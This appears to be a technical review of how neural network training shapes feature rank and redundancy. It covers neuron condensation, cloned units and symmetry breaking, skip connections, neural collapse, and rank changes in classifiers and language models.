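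The count starts low because the neurons are nearly linearly dependent. With weights and biases between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$, a tanh unit is almost linear on inputs between −1 and 1, so its output is roughly $wx+b$. All such functions are combinations of $x$ and the constant 1, so the count starts at about two. The exact rank is still almost surely full at initialisation, by the argument for random analytic layers.

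Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss. A network whose count is $p$ is close to a network with only $p$ units in its last hidden layer, so its error cannot be much below that of the best such network. Reducing the loss much below that level therefore requires a higher count. But the bound is loose. With 50 units, $p=10$ and outgoing weights of total squared length 1, it allows the error to be 0.13 below that of the best ten-unit network. The bound also does not show that raising the count improves the fit. The network learned faster when they spread the first layer's units evenly over the input range, but this initialisation also made the units much steeper, which by itself helps fit a rapidly oscillating function.

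Condensation and the staircase are compatible because a layer can have few groups relative to its width and still have more independent features than it had at the start. A layer of 100 ReLU units that goes from one group to five has more independent features, but 95 of its units are still redundant. Xu and colleagues explain the staircase by the appearance of new groups, each of which adds an independent feature. They also object that Yang and colleagues overlooked the scale of the initial weights, which determines whether units condense.

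The explanation does not fully account for the cosine experiment. There the count starts low because the units are nearly linear, even though their weights point in different directions. Three of the networks also ended with no redundancy by this measure, probably because an oscillating target needs many features. Because the threshold is fixed, the count can also rise when features grow but their directions stay the same. For example, multiplying all the features by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100.

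### Weight decay and large initial weights

The phase diagram describes training without weight decay. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, studied what happens when a ReLU network starts in the linear regime and weight decay stays on for a long time. The input is a single number $x$, and unit $k$ has incoming weight and bias $(w_k,b_k)=r_k(\cos\theta_k,\sin\theta_k)$. With $e_i=f(x_i)-y_i$ and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the equations of motion are

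$$\frac{da_k}{dt}=-2r_kq(\theta_k)-\lambda a_k,\quad \frac{dr_k}{dt}=-2a_kq(\theta_k)-\lambda r_k,\quad \frac{d\theta_k}{dt}=-\frac{2a_k}{r_k}q'(\theta_k),$$

$$q(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i e_i\operatorname{ReLU}(x_i\cos\theta+\sin\theta).$$

Weight decay affects the direction $\theta_k$ only through the errors $e_i$, because it does not appear in the equation for $\theta_k$ itself. Without weight decay, the units stop turning once the network fits the data perfectly, because no errors remain. Weight decay keeps the errors from disappearing completely, so the units keep turning, in three stages.

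1. **Fitting.** The network fits the data quickly, with little change in the units' directions. Weight decay then holds the outputs slightly short of the labels. If $K$ measures how strongly a small gradient step moves an output, the shortfall is a fraction $\lambda/(K+\lambda)$ of the label, or 0.01% for $K=10$ and $\lambda=0.001$.
2. **Compression.** Weight decay shrinks the weights, and $K$ shrinks with them, at first by a factor $e^{-2\lambda t}$. The remaining errors therefore grow, and so do the dips and peaks of $q$. Units with positive outgoing weights turn towards the dips and those with negative ones towards the peaks. With $n$ inputs, there are at most $4n$ dips and peaks in total.
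3. **Condensation.** The sizes of the units settle when their growth balances weight decay, at $q=-\lambda/2$ for positive units. Units near the same dip then approach each other exponentially, with the angle between them shrinking at a rate of about $\lambda$.

They tested this with 200 units, initial weights of standard deviation 0.12, $\lambda=0.001$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The data were four points from a function with two bends. The loss reached its minimum after 447 steps, when the units still pointed in widely scattered directions. The units' sizes settled after about 16,000 steps, and by step 80,000 the active units formed tight groups. Grouping takes this long because, at the predicted rate for these settings, the angle between two units shrinks by a factor of $e$ only about every 10,000 steps.

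Without weight decay, the same network fitted the data but did not condense. With small initial weights and no weight decay, it formed two similar dominant groups, but it fitted the data more slowly and left some weak active units scattered. With weight decay, every active unit joined a group, and one of these groups was weak, with an almost constant output.

The theorems do not prove that one stage leads to the next. The result for the first stage assumes a very wide network, the second requires each unit to stay active on the same inputs, and the third assumes slowly moving dips and exactly balanced incoming and outgoing weights. The experiments support these conditions but cover only two-layer networks with one-dimensional inputs. On targets with three bends, the units formed more groups than needed, so condensation does not always produce the smallest possible network.

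Xu, Lin and colleagues also trained a pair of two-layer transformers on a task that combines simple additions and subtractions, one with weight decay of 0.8 and one without. With weight decay, the weight vectors that produce the queries and keys became aligned, and the model was much more accurate on two combinations left out of training. But each model was trained only once, and weight decay also shrinks the weights, so the comparison cannot show that alignment caused the improvement.

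## Why gradient descent does not separate identical units

Condensation brings units close together, usually without making them equal. If two units have equal incoming and outgoing weights, they receive equal gradients and stay equal throughout training. Units with the same output on every input are called cloned units. But small differences between near-clones can grow, and rounding errors in a graphics processor can be enough to start this growth.

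### Two units with equal weights

Suppose the network $f(x)=a_1e^{w_1x}+a_2e^{w_2x}$ starts with $a_1=a_2=1$ and $w_1=w_2=0$, and we train it with squared error on the single input $x=1$ with label 4. The output is 2, so the error is −2 and all four gradients equal −4. A step with learning rate 0.05 moves both outgoing weights to 1.2 and both incoming weights to 0.2. The units are still identical, so they also receive equal updates at the next step.

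If only the outgoing weights change, to 1.5 and 0.5, the output is still 2, but the gradients for the incoming weights are −6 and −2. One step moves these incoming weights to 0.3 and 0.1, and the two features are then linearly independent.

Swapping two units never changes the network's function, so equal units receive equal gradients and stay equal, whatever the data and loss. For this two-unit network, Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, find every smooth set of weights that training with infinitely small steps can never leave, for any data and loss. The only three are the set where the units are equal, the set where they are not, and the two combined. Under such training, units that start out different therefore never become exactly equal in finite time, although they can keep getting closer.

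Real training takes finite steps. Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, bound how much one step can change the distance between two units. Let $\theta_i$ be all the incoming and outgoing weights of unit $i$, $\eta$ the learning rate and $K$ the largest curvature of the loss. Then

$$(1-\eta K)\,\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|\le\|\theta_i^{\text{new}}-\theta_j^{\text{new}}\|\le(1+\eta K)\,\|\theta_i-\theta_j\| .$$

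If $\eta K=0.01$, two units that differ by $10^{-6}$ need at least 1,390 steps before they differ by 1. The lower bound shows that distinct units cannot merge while $\eta<1/K$, though they can at larger learning rates. Because $K$ changes during training, the threshold $1/K$ changes too.

### The cloning theorem

Joudaki and colleagues extend the two-unit argument to groups of units in networks of any depth. They divide each layer's units into blocks, with each network input and output in its own block. The weights between two connected blocks form a table with one row per sending unit and one column per receiving unit. If all the row sums are equal and all the column sums are equal in every such table, then the units in each block have identical outputs on every input, and gradient descent keeps them identical.

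For example, let two cloned units with output $h$ feed two other cloned units through the weights

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both columns sum to 4, so each receiving unit gets $4h$. Backpropagation sends the same error signal $\delta$ to both receiving units, and both rows sum to 4, so each sending unit receives $4\delta$. The gradient for a weight is the sender's output times the receiver's error signal, which is $h\delta$ for all four weights. If a step subtracts 0.1 from each weight, the 3s become 2.9, the 1s become 0.9, and every row and column sums to 3.8. The sums are still equal, so by induction they stay equal after every step.

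Earlier results required the weights within a table to be equal, but this theorem shows that clones can have different weights and remain clones. The four weights connecting one pair of clones to another can only change together, so a network whose units all come in pairs can change in roughly a quarter as many independent directions as usual.

The argument applies to each training example separately, so neither the order of the examples nor the batch size matters. Momentum adds a running average of past gradients, which is also the same for all the weights in a table. Adam divides this average by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Both averages are equal within a table, so the updates are too, provided that the optimiser's stored averages are equal within each table when cloning begins.

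Plain weight decay does not separate clones, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor and so equal sums of weights stay equal. Joudaki and colleagues list weight decay as a possible exception, and it can be one if Adam rescales the decay term separately for each weight and the weights within a table differ.

The theorem also covers convolutional channels, attention heads, skip connections and batch normalisation, if the blocks match from layer to layer. Batch normalisation keeps the features of random networks diverse, but it cannot separate two identical units because it transforms both in the same way.

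### When similar units drift apart

The theorem does not cover units that are only similar. For two units in a network with one hidden layer, a short calculation shows what happens to a small difference. Start from two clones with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $a$. Move one to $(w+u,\,a+b)$ and the other to $(w-u,\,a-b)$. With a smooth activation $\phi$ and the network's error $e_i$ on input $i$, the squared error changes by approximately

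$$2\sum_i e_i\Big(a\,\phi''(w^\top x_i)\,(u^\top x_i)^2+2b\,\phi'(w^\top x_i)\,u^\top x_i\Big).$$

The second term changes sign when $b$ does. For small enough $u$ it outweighs the first, so some differences between the units reduce the loss unless $\sum_ie_i\phi'(w^\top x_i)x_i$ is zero. This sum is proportional to the gradient for the incoming weights, so it is zero only when those weights have stopped changing. Until then, the loss has a saddle shape around the clones, and a random disturbance will almost always have a component that grows. Near a minimum the growth slows, and the first term can even shrink the difference between the units.

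The random choice of training batches does not provide the necessary disturbance, because each example's gradient treats clones alike. It can even pull similar units together, according to Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*. Near the clones, the effect of this noise on the distance $q$ between two units is proportional to $q$, which suggests the model

$$dq=\mu q\,dt+\zeta q\,dB .$$

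Here $\mu$ is the rate at which the average gradient pushes the units apart, $\zeta$ is the strength of the noise and $B$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The logarithm of $q$ drifts at rate $\mu-\zeta^2/2$. With $\mu=0.01$ and $\zeta=0.2$, this rate is −0.01, so the units usually converge even though the average gradient pushes them apart.

Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, after replacing ReLU with GELU. In several layers they found large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights, and higher learning rates typically left fewer independent neurons. This fits both the noise explanation and the bound above, which allows units to merge only at high learning rates. The noise explanation also predicts that smaller batches should leave fewer independent neurons, but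 changing the batch size had no simple effect.

### The cloning experiments

Joudaki and colleagues tested the theorem by deliberately cloning units. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data, then made a copy in which every unit appeared twice. Halving the copied weights between hidden layers kept every activation the same. They trained the original and the copy for another 500 passes and measured the fraction of the variance in the units' activations explained by the average of each pair, where 1 means perfect cloning.

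With plain gradient descent, each unit in the doubled multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network) stayed identical to its copy, and the network could do no more than the original. Adam did not separate the copies either. Dropout did, because it switches them off at different times and so gives them different gradients.

Adding Gaussian noise to the gradients also worked. In multilayer perceptrons, a single noisy step of relative size 0.01 was enough to start the separation, and stronger noise generally made it faster. In Joudaki and colleagues' formula, this relative size means that the noise in each weight's gradient has a standard deviation of 0.01 times the length of the whole gradient. Their standard perceptron has about a million weights after doubling, so the noise vector is about ten times as long as the gradient. Because the differences grow by themselves, far weaker noise should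 in principle also work, but more slowly.

Vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, also left the cloned state after a small disturbance but did not move far from it. Joudaki and colleagues do not establish why, or whether a network that leaves the cloned state can learn as well as one with fresh random weights. The second question matters in practice when clones form while a network learns a sequence of tasks.

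### Flat directions and slow learning

Cloned units are a special case of linearly dependent features. When features are linearly dependent, some changes to the outgoing weights leave the output unchanged, so the loss is exactly flat in those directions. Each unit in the next layer has one independent flat direction per redundant feature. A layer of 100 units with 40 redundant features that feeds another 100 units therefore has 4,000 independent flat directions in the space of its 10,000 outgoing weights.

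Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, prove that such changes can be made in all layers at once and at any distance without affecting the outputs on the data. They also measured how much of the flatness comes from dependent features in networks with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Once the networks fitted the data accurately, dependent features accounted for 0–7% of the directions in the weights of the second and third layers, while flat directions of any kind made up 16–64%. Most of the difference came from ReLU units that are inactive on part of the data, so that some changes to their weights have no effect. The calculation held each unit's activation pattern fixed. It counted only exact dependence, up to a tolerance of $10^{-9}$, and so left out the near dependence that is common in trained networks.

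A flat direction does not itself slow training, because moving along it does not reduce the loss. Training slows when units are almost dependent and a good fit requires the small difference between them. For example, if two feature columns of length one have a cosine of 0.99, their Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1.99 for their sum and 0.01 for their difference, so the error along the sum shrinks 199 times faster than the error along the difference.

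### Orhan and Pitkow's three singularities

Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, proposed this mechanism as one reason why deep networks are hard to train. A singularity, in their sense, is a setting of the weights at which the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has eigenvalues equal to zero. They distinguish three kinds:

- an overlap singularity, where two units have the same incoming weights;
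- an elimination singularity, where a unit has no effect because its incoming or outgoing weights are zero;
- a linear dependence singularity, where one unit's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of others.

Earlier researchers studied overlap and elimination in shallow networks, and Saxe and colleagues studied linear dependence in deep linear networks. Orhan and Pitkow considered all three together and looked for their effects in deep nonlinear networks.

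One study trained 100 plain networks on CIFAR-100, each with 30 hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and no skip connections. The runs differed only in their initial weights and random batches, but performance varied widely. The study compared the 10 best and 10 worst runs by average training accuracy. It measured near linear dependence as the share of the variance in each layer's features that lies in the top three directions, averaged over the layers. This share was significantly higher in the worst networks, which also had smaller incoming weights, more strongly correlated units and more Hessian eigenvalues near zero. The pattern recurred on two other data sets.

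The architecture was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the differences. But the comparison cannot show which of the three singularities mattered, because they all varied together. It also cannot show that they caused the slow learning, because some random draws may both weaken the signal and align the features.

### What skip connections change

A skip connection keeps two units with the same trainable incoming weights distinct by adding a different input to each. Orhan and Pitkow found that networks with skip connections had fewer Hessian eigenvalues near zero early in training and learned faster. To test whether better initialisation alone explained the benefit, they tried to cancel the skip connections at initialisation by subtracting the identity matrix from each weight matrix. Performance fell only slightly, and they concluded that initialisation was not the full explanation.

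The test is weaker than it looks, because in a ReLU network the subtraction does not cancel the skip connection. With zero biases, a layer with features $x$ and original weights $W$ computes

$$\operatorname{ReLU}\big((W-I)x\big)+x=\max(Wx,\,x),$$

where the maximum applies to each unit separately. A plain layer would compute $\max(Wx,0)$. After the first layer, the features in these networks are never negative, so every unit still passes on at least its full skip input. In a linear network the subtraction would have cancelled the skip connection exactly.

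Orhan and Pitkow replaced the identity in the skip connections with other fixed matrices and varied how many distinct directions these matrices supplied. Random orthogonal matrices, which give the units mutually perpendicular skip inputs, trained slightly better than the identity. Accuracy fell as more units shared the same skip input. Less orthogonal matrices also did worse when their eigenvalues all had size 1, even though gradients did not vanish. This suggests that giving units distinct inputs helps for reasons beyond keeping gradients large.

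### Exact linear dependence in nonlinear networks

Orhan and Pitkow state that linear dependence singularities "can arise exactly only in linear networks". The earlier example of six ReLU units in three opposite pairs contradicts this. In a supplementary note, they make the weaker claim that exact dependence may never occur except when units saturate together. The six units don't fit that exception either, because three of them are active on almost every input. *ReLU$^k$ Neural de Rham Complexes* (2026) rules out opposite pairs by assumption because several of them can create additional linear dependencies.

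The statement is nearly right for most analytic activations. By Zhang's theorem, units in such networks are linearly dependent as functions only if they are identical, constant or zero, and Orhan and Pitkow classify identical and zero units under the other two singularities. For ReLU, random weights almost never produce exactly opposite pairs, but the mirrored initialisation that preserves dynamical isometry is designed to create them.

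Exact linear dependence among the six units gives the loss a flat direction, but gradient descent can break the dependence, whereas it cannot separate cloned units. Opposite units are active on different inputs, so they receive different gradients, and one step is generally enough.

### Training from identical features

*Beyond Signal Propagation* (Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that networks can recover from duplication. It introduces ConstNet, a convolutional image network with skip connections in which all the features of a layer start identical. The first layer averages the colour channels, and the convolutions that the skip connections bypass start at zero. The skip connections cannot separate the features because they carry identical inputs.

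After 300 passes through CIFAR-10, ConstNet reached a test accuracy of 95.37%, compared with 95.40% for the same network with random starting weights. When Blumenfeld and colleagues forced every computation to be exactly repeatable, its accuracy was 24.79%. The cloning theorem explains this failure, since a network with identical features in every layer can do no more than one with a single feature per layer.

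Rounding error broke the symmetry. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that varies from run to run, and the rounded sum depends on the order. In double-precision arithmetic, for instance, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ and $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Such errors give identical features slightly different gradients, and the differences grow because the cloned state is unstable.

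Rounding errors are not a reliable remedy. With 200 passes instead of 300, about a third of the runs on one type of GPU separated their features too late to recover fully. On another type, more than half ended below 80% accuracy. The table below shows the average test accuracy after 200 passes.

| GPU and number format | Varying rounding errors | No dropout | 0.1% dropout | 1% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
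| GTX-1080, 32-bit | yes | 94.09% | 94.83% | 94.80% |
| GTX-1080, 32-bit | no | 24.96% | 92.72% | 92.99% |
| RTX-2080, 32-bit | yes | 77.81% | 94.78% | 94.82% |
| RTX-2080, 32-bit | no | 24.80% | 92.69% | 92.58% |
| RTX-2080, 16-bit | yes | 38.61% | 94.58% | 94.62% |
| RTX-2080, 16-bit | no | 22.55% | 91.99% | 92.55% |

Dropping one unit in a thousand was enough to make every configuration train successfully. Dropout alone still left a gap of one to three points, because the standard set-up does not apply it to the first convolutional layer, where the features stayed identical. Applying dropout to all layers closed the gap. ConstNet also failed at high learning rates at which randomly initialised networks still trained.

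### How differences spread through a network

Noise can separate identical channels throughout a network only if the differences it creates reach the other layers. Blumenfeld and colleagues showed this with LeakyNet, which has 13 convolutional layers and no skip connections. They initialised its layers either to copy each channel or to replace every channel with the average of all channels. Both kinds of layer have the same effect while the channels are identical. Once small differences appear, a copying layer passes them on, but an averaging layer shrinks independent differences by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ for $d$ channels and gives every channel the same remainder.

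| Copying layers | Averaging layers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 94.05% |
| 12 | 1 | 94.34% |
| 10 | 3 | 93.47% |
| 8 | 5 | 87.85% |
| 6 | 7 | 44.89% |
| 0 | 13 | 29.77% |

With random weights the same network reached 95.57%. Most layers therefore have to let small differences through, which the skip connections do in ConstNet.

In a simpler experiment, Blumenfeld and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 or 1,024 units on handwritten digits, giving groups of units the same random incoming weights. The outgoing weights were random and different, so gradient descent could separate the copies, but networks that started with fewer distinct features still had higher test error after 7,500 steps. Mixing 1% of independent random weights into each copy removed most of this increase in error.

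At least in these image networks, then, high accuracy does not require random differences between units at the start. The difference between units can be tiny and can arise during training, as long as it can grow and spread. Random initial weights are still the simplest way to create it, because they work from the first step and do not depend on the hardware.

In almost every layer of ConstNet, the average correlation between filters converged to a similar value whether the starting weights were identical or random. The redundancy of the trained features therefore depended mainly on training and little on how diverse the initial weights were.

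## Feature rank during ordinary training

The effect of training on the feature matrix $H$ is easiest to see in a network trained on one fixed task. In classifiers, training tends to concentrate $H$ in about as many directions as there are classes, or fewer. In sequence models, the rank can fall in some layers and rise in others, depending on the starting weights. The network may be dropping directions that the task does not need, so a falling rank is not by itself a sign of trouble.

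### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described what they called neural collapse, which happens to a classifier that keeps training after it labels every training example correctly. In the last hidden layer, the feature vectors of each class converge to the class mean. The class means, measured from their average, become equally long and equally far apart, and the readout's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.

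With three classes, the centred class means point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. With $K$ classes, they point to the corners of a regular simplex, and the cosine between any two is $-1/(K-1)$. For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. No arrangement of $K$ vectors has a larger minimum angle between pairs.

The centred class means add up to zero, so each one is minus the sum of the others, and the $K$ means span only $K-1$ dimensions. Once every example's features equal its class mean, the centred feature matrix has rank $K-1$, however many inputs and units there are. A layer of 512 units that separates ten equally common classes then uses nine directions of equal strength, and its effective rank, stable rank and participation ratio are all 9. Without centring, the overall mean can add a tenth direction.

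Training approaches this limit without reaching it, and some measures of rank fall much more slowly than others along the way. Suppose all but the nine largest singular values have shrunk to 1% of the size of those nine, so that $H$ has nine singular values of 1 and 503 of 0.01. The exact rank is still 512. The stable rank is 9.05 and the participation ratio 9.1, but the effective rank is about 73, because it uses unsquared singular values and the 503 small ones together make up more than a third of the total. "About $K-1$ directions" therefore describes near dependence, and it can be true by one measure while another still gives dozens of directions.

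### Rank in trained image classifiers

Feng and colleagues measured how many feature directions six trained networks need to classify ImageNet photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes. Using validation images, they computed the principal components of each network's final features, which are the perpendicular directions in which the features vary most. They then kept only the top few components and classified the images with the network's own readout. The table gives the smallest number of components that preserves 95% of each network's accuracy. For ResNet-50, which classifies 76.1% of images correctly, the threshold is about 72.3%.

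| Network | Type | Directions needed | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 149 | 512 | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 131 | 2,048 | 6% |
| GluMixer-24 | fully connected | 199 | 384 | 52% |
| ResMLP-S24 | fully connected | 196 | 384 | 51% |
| Swin-T | transformer | 344 | 768 | 45% |
| ViT-T | transformer | 109 | 192 | 57% |

With a thousand classes, full neural collapse would need 999 directions. ResNet-18 has only 512 units, so it cannot represent that many, and ResNet-50 uses far fewer than its 2,048 available dimensions. A thousand classes fit into 131 dimensions because their directions need not be exactly perpendicular or opposite. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in absolute value, small enough for a readout to tell most classes apart.

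The scores of different classes then depend on one another. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 scores from 512 features and a bias, so at least 487 of the scores are exact linear combinations of the others on every image. Feng and colleagues report that the scores of a few other classes, some of them unrelated, can determine the score of a given class. They call this an independence deficit and expect it to hurt performance on data where each class needs its own representation.

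These numbers show how few directions the trained networks need, but not that training reduced the count, because an untrained network classifies at chance and the same test gives no baseline. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) tracks feature rank during training and reports that it falls as the network learns. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers ended with an effective rank at or near zero. This measure is a smoothed count of the directions that matter at a chosen resolution, unlike the entropy-based effective rank, which is never below 1. The smoothed count can also fall when the features only get smaller.

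### Why depth and weight decay favour low rank

Neural collapse is already a low-rank arrangement when a layer is much wider than the number of classes. In deeper networks, arrangements with even fewer directions can have an advantage over it. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, show this in a simplified classifier called the deep unconstrained features model. It treats the features $H$ as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any features at all, and puts $L$ linear layers on top. The class scores are

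$$Z=HW_1W_2\cdots W_L .$$

Training minimises cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, by gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no weight decay. The loss can approach zero only if the weights grow forever. Lyu and Li showed that once the loss is low enough, any direction the weights settle into is a stationary point of another problem, which is to minimise the total squared size of all the matrices while keeping every example's correct score at least 1 above each wrong score.

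The cost of a given $Z$ in this problem has a simple form. Count $H$ among the matrices, so that there are $M=L+1$ of them. Gradient descent conserves the difference between $W_l^\top W_l$ and $W_{l+1}W_{l+1}^\top$, and as the weights grow this fixed difference becomes negligible. The matrices therefore come to share the same singular values. Since their product must have the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $Z$, each matrix has singular values $\sigma_i^{1/M}$, and the total cost is

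$$\|H\|_F^2+\sum_{l}\|W_l\|_F^2=M\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/M}.$$

With $M=2$, the total squared size of the weights needed to produce $Z$ is proportional to the sum of its singular values. As $M$ grows, the exponent $2/M$ goes to zero, so each nonzero singular value contributes about 1 whatever its size, and the sum approaches the rank of $Z$. In a deep stack, strengthening an existing direction therefore increases the total squared size much less than adding a new one does. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to this total, so it also pushes towards low rank.

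With ten classes and one example of each, neural collapse gives $Z$ nine singular values of 1. Placing the classes in five opposite pairs on five perpendicular axes instead gives five singular values of 2. The classes can also sit at the corners of a regular ten-sided polygon in a plane, but neighbouring classes are then so close that the two singular values must both be 26.2 to keep the scores 1 apart. The table shows $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/M}$ for each arrangement.

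| Arrangement | Rank | $M=2$ | $M=3$ | $M=5$ | $M=11$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Five opposite pairs | 5 | 10 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Ten-sided polygon | 2 | 52.4 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 |

Neural collapse is the best of the three only at $M=2$. Garrod and colleagues prove more generally that neural collapse is a local optimum but not the global one with two linear layers and at least six classes, or with three or more layers and at least four classes. As depth goes to infinity, the regular polygon becomes optimal among solutions in which each class has collapsed to a point, the class means have equal length and $Z$ is positive semidefinite.

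They explain the advantage by the size of the scores. If the squared entries of each of the $L$ matrices sum to 1 and each matrix has $r$ equal singular values, the product has size $r^{-L/2}$. With ten classes and four linear layers, a rank-2 solution produces scores about 20 times as large as neural collapse with weights of the same size. The larger scores more than make up for the smaller angles between classes.

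Depth also affects the path of training. In a balanced stack, a singular value of the product grows at a relative rate proportional to $\sigma^{1-2/M}$ when the loss gradient is equally strong along all singular directions. At $M=2$ the rate does not depend on $\sigma$, so the ratios between singular values stay constant. At $M=5$, a singular value ten times as large grows about four times as fast in relative terms. The gap between strong and weak directions therefore widens early in training, before the weak ones contribute.

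When Garrod and colleagues trained such models on ten classes from five random starts at each depth, the effective rank of the final scores fell as depth increased. In the runs that ended at rank 2, the classes formed a regular polygon, as the theorem predicts.

Neural collapse is still what people usually see in practice, partly because it remains a local optimum at every depth. Garrod and colleagues also prove that in wide enough networks random starting weights steer early training towards it, so width counteracts the effect of depth. Earlier studies of the same model with a penalty on squared weights also found that lower-rank solutions were better, but needed unusually strong penalties before training left neural collapse. Those studies penalised the features directly, whereas ordinary weight decay acts only on the weights that produce them. These results are all for linear layers on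 top of unrestricted features. In networks with activation functions, weight decay can also lower the rank by making units condense into groups.

### Collapse at the start and compression during training

A low rank at the end of training may have been present from the first step. *Representations Have Trajectories* checks for this by recording the rank at intervals throughout training. Its networks learned linear maps from 64 inputs to 64 outputs using 32 examples. The runs differed in the rank of the target map (from 1 to 64), depth, activation, optimiser and starting weights. The study recorded the lowest stable rank in any layer. It classed a run as destructively collapsed if this value was at most 1.05 both at its lowest point and at the end of training, and if the final effective rank was at most 1.5.

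Of 6,804 runs in the main grid, 2,846 met this definition. All of them already had a stable rank of at most 1.05 at the first measurement, one gradient step after initialisation. Half of the grid deliberately started from rank-one weights, and 54.4% of those runs collapsed, compared with 29.3% of the runs with ordinary starting weights. These collapses are the same failures that deep random networks show before any training. Skip connections helped here too. In a second pool, which used one random seed and included extra runs with skip connections, 8.5% of residual networks collapsed, compared with 43.6% of plain ones.

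The grid includes no measurements from before the first step, so a single oversized step may have caused some of the collapses. In the second pool, 152 of the collapsed runs also diverged, and exploding activations concentrate in one direction on their own.

Another 187 of the 4,084 runs in that pool fell to a stable rank of 1.5 or less and later recovered. Of these, 83% reached a training loss below 0.001, compared with 27% of all other runs. Fitting the target requires some recovery, so this difference does not show that recovery causes success. A linear readout on features of rank $k$ can produce only outputs of rank at most $k$. If the target outputs have 16 equal singular values, features of rank one leave at least $15/16$ of the target's squared size unexplained. A network near rank one must therefore gain feature directions to fit such a target.

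Rank-one features at the first step thus result from poor initialisation. Compression caused by training itself can be found only in networks that begin with a high feature rank and lose it while their loss improves.

### Sequence models

Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, report such a case. They trained six residual feedforward blocks with 64 features and no attention on sequences drawn from 16 symbols. A Markov chain generated the sequences, so each symbol depended only on the one before. They replaced some symbols with zeros, and the network had to guess the originals. For a chain with a short memory, the effective rank was as follows.

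| | Input | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| After 10,000 steps | 14.4 | 13.6 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The starting network had almost the same rank in every layer, so the decline with depth came from training. Most of the decline came late in training. The rank after the third block stayed near 8 until about step 8,000, then dropped to 3.4. For a chain with a memory of about seven steps instead of one, the rank stayed between about 8 and 11 in all layers. Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the network keeps the directions that matter for prediction and discards the rest.

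Their design doesn't support that conclusion. Without attention, the network processes each position alone, so at every hidden position it receives only zeros and can do no better than predict the overall frequencies of the 16 symbols. The loss counts only hidden positions, so training never corrects what the network computes for visible symbols. Haggi-Mani and Rish measured the rank on visible symbols, so the decline is a side effect of fitting one constant answer. The 4,096 rows of their feature matrix also contain at most 16 different vectors, one per symbol. The long-memory chain used those symbols less evenly, which lowered its rank at the input from 14.4 to 11.2.

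Haggi-Mani and Rish first averaged the 64 positions of each sequence, so that $H$ had one row per sequence. This nearly reversed the comparison, because the features for the long-memory chain also appeared to compress, by a factor of 6.5. Each sequence from that chain tends to stay on a few symbols, so the averages fall into a few clusters even if the network does no compression.

Measurements by Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, show how much the starting weights matter. They trained the same transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, to forecast time series, once from random weights and once from weights that had already learned language. They computed effective rank from the eigenvalues of the centred covariance matrix, which squares the singular values. Averaged over the 28 layers, with 1,024 features each, the results were:

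| Starting weights | Input | Rank at start | Rank after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | time series | about 440 | about 10 |
| Pretrained on language | time series | about 50 | about 27 |
| Pretrained on language | text | about 165 | about 25 |

When the network was trained from random weights, its feature rank collapsed in nearly all layers together within 500 steps, while its forecasts improved. A failure of initialisation cannot explain the collapse, because the network started with hundreds of active directions. The pretrained network started out compressed, then gained rank on time series in layers 8 to 17 and lost it in the earlier and later layers.

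By the end of training, the two networks arranged simple waveforms similarly in layer 13. Roger and colleagues compared the arrangements using a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale, and found values between 0.86 and 0.99, where 1 means the same arrangement. But the randomly started network represented a sine wave as a clean arc, with 72–73% of the variance in two directions, while the pretrained network spread it over more directions, with 25–41% in two. The randomly started network also needed 6.8 times as many steps to reach the same forecasting error. Pretraining could have caused both the higher rank and the faster learning, so the comparison does not show that the higher rank caused the faster learning. It also covers only one model and one collection of time series.

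Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured the effective rank of the features in eight trained language models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 16 million tokens of text. The rank rose through roughly the first fifth of the layers and then levelled off. Qwen2.5-1.5B was an exception, as its rank dipped by about 80 dimensions in the middle layers.

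In the last fifth of the layers, the updates each layer added to the residual stream became up to ten times longer and concentrated on fewer directions. Predictions also sharpened in these layers. When Lombardo and colleagues applied the model's final readout directly to the features of earlier layers, it rarely recovered the model's eventual next token before this final fifth.

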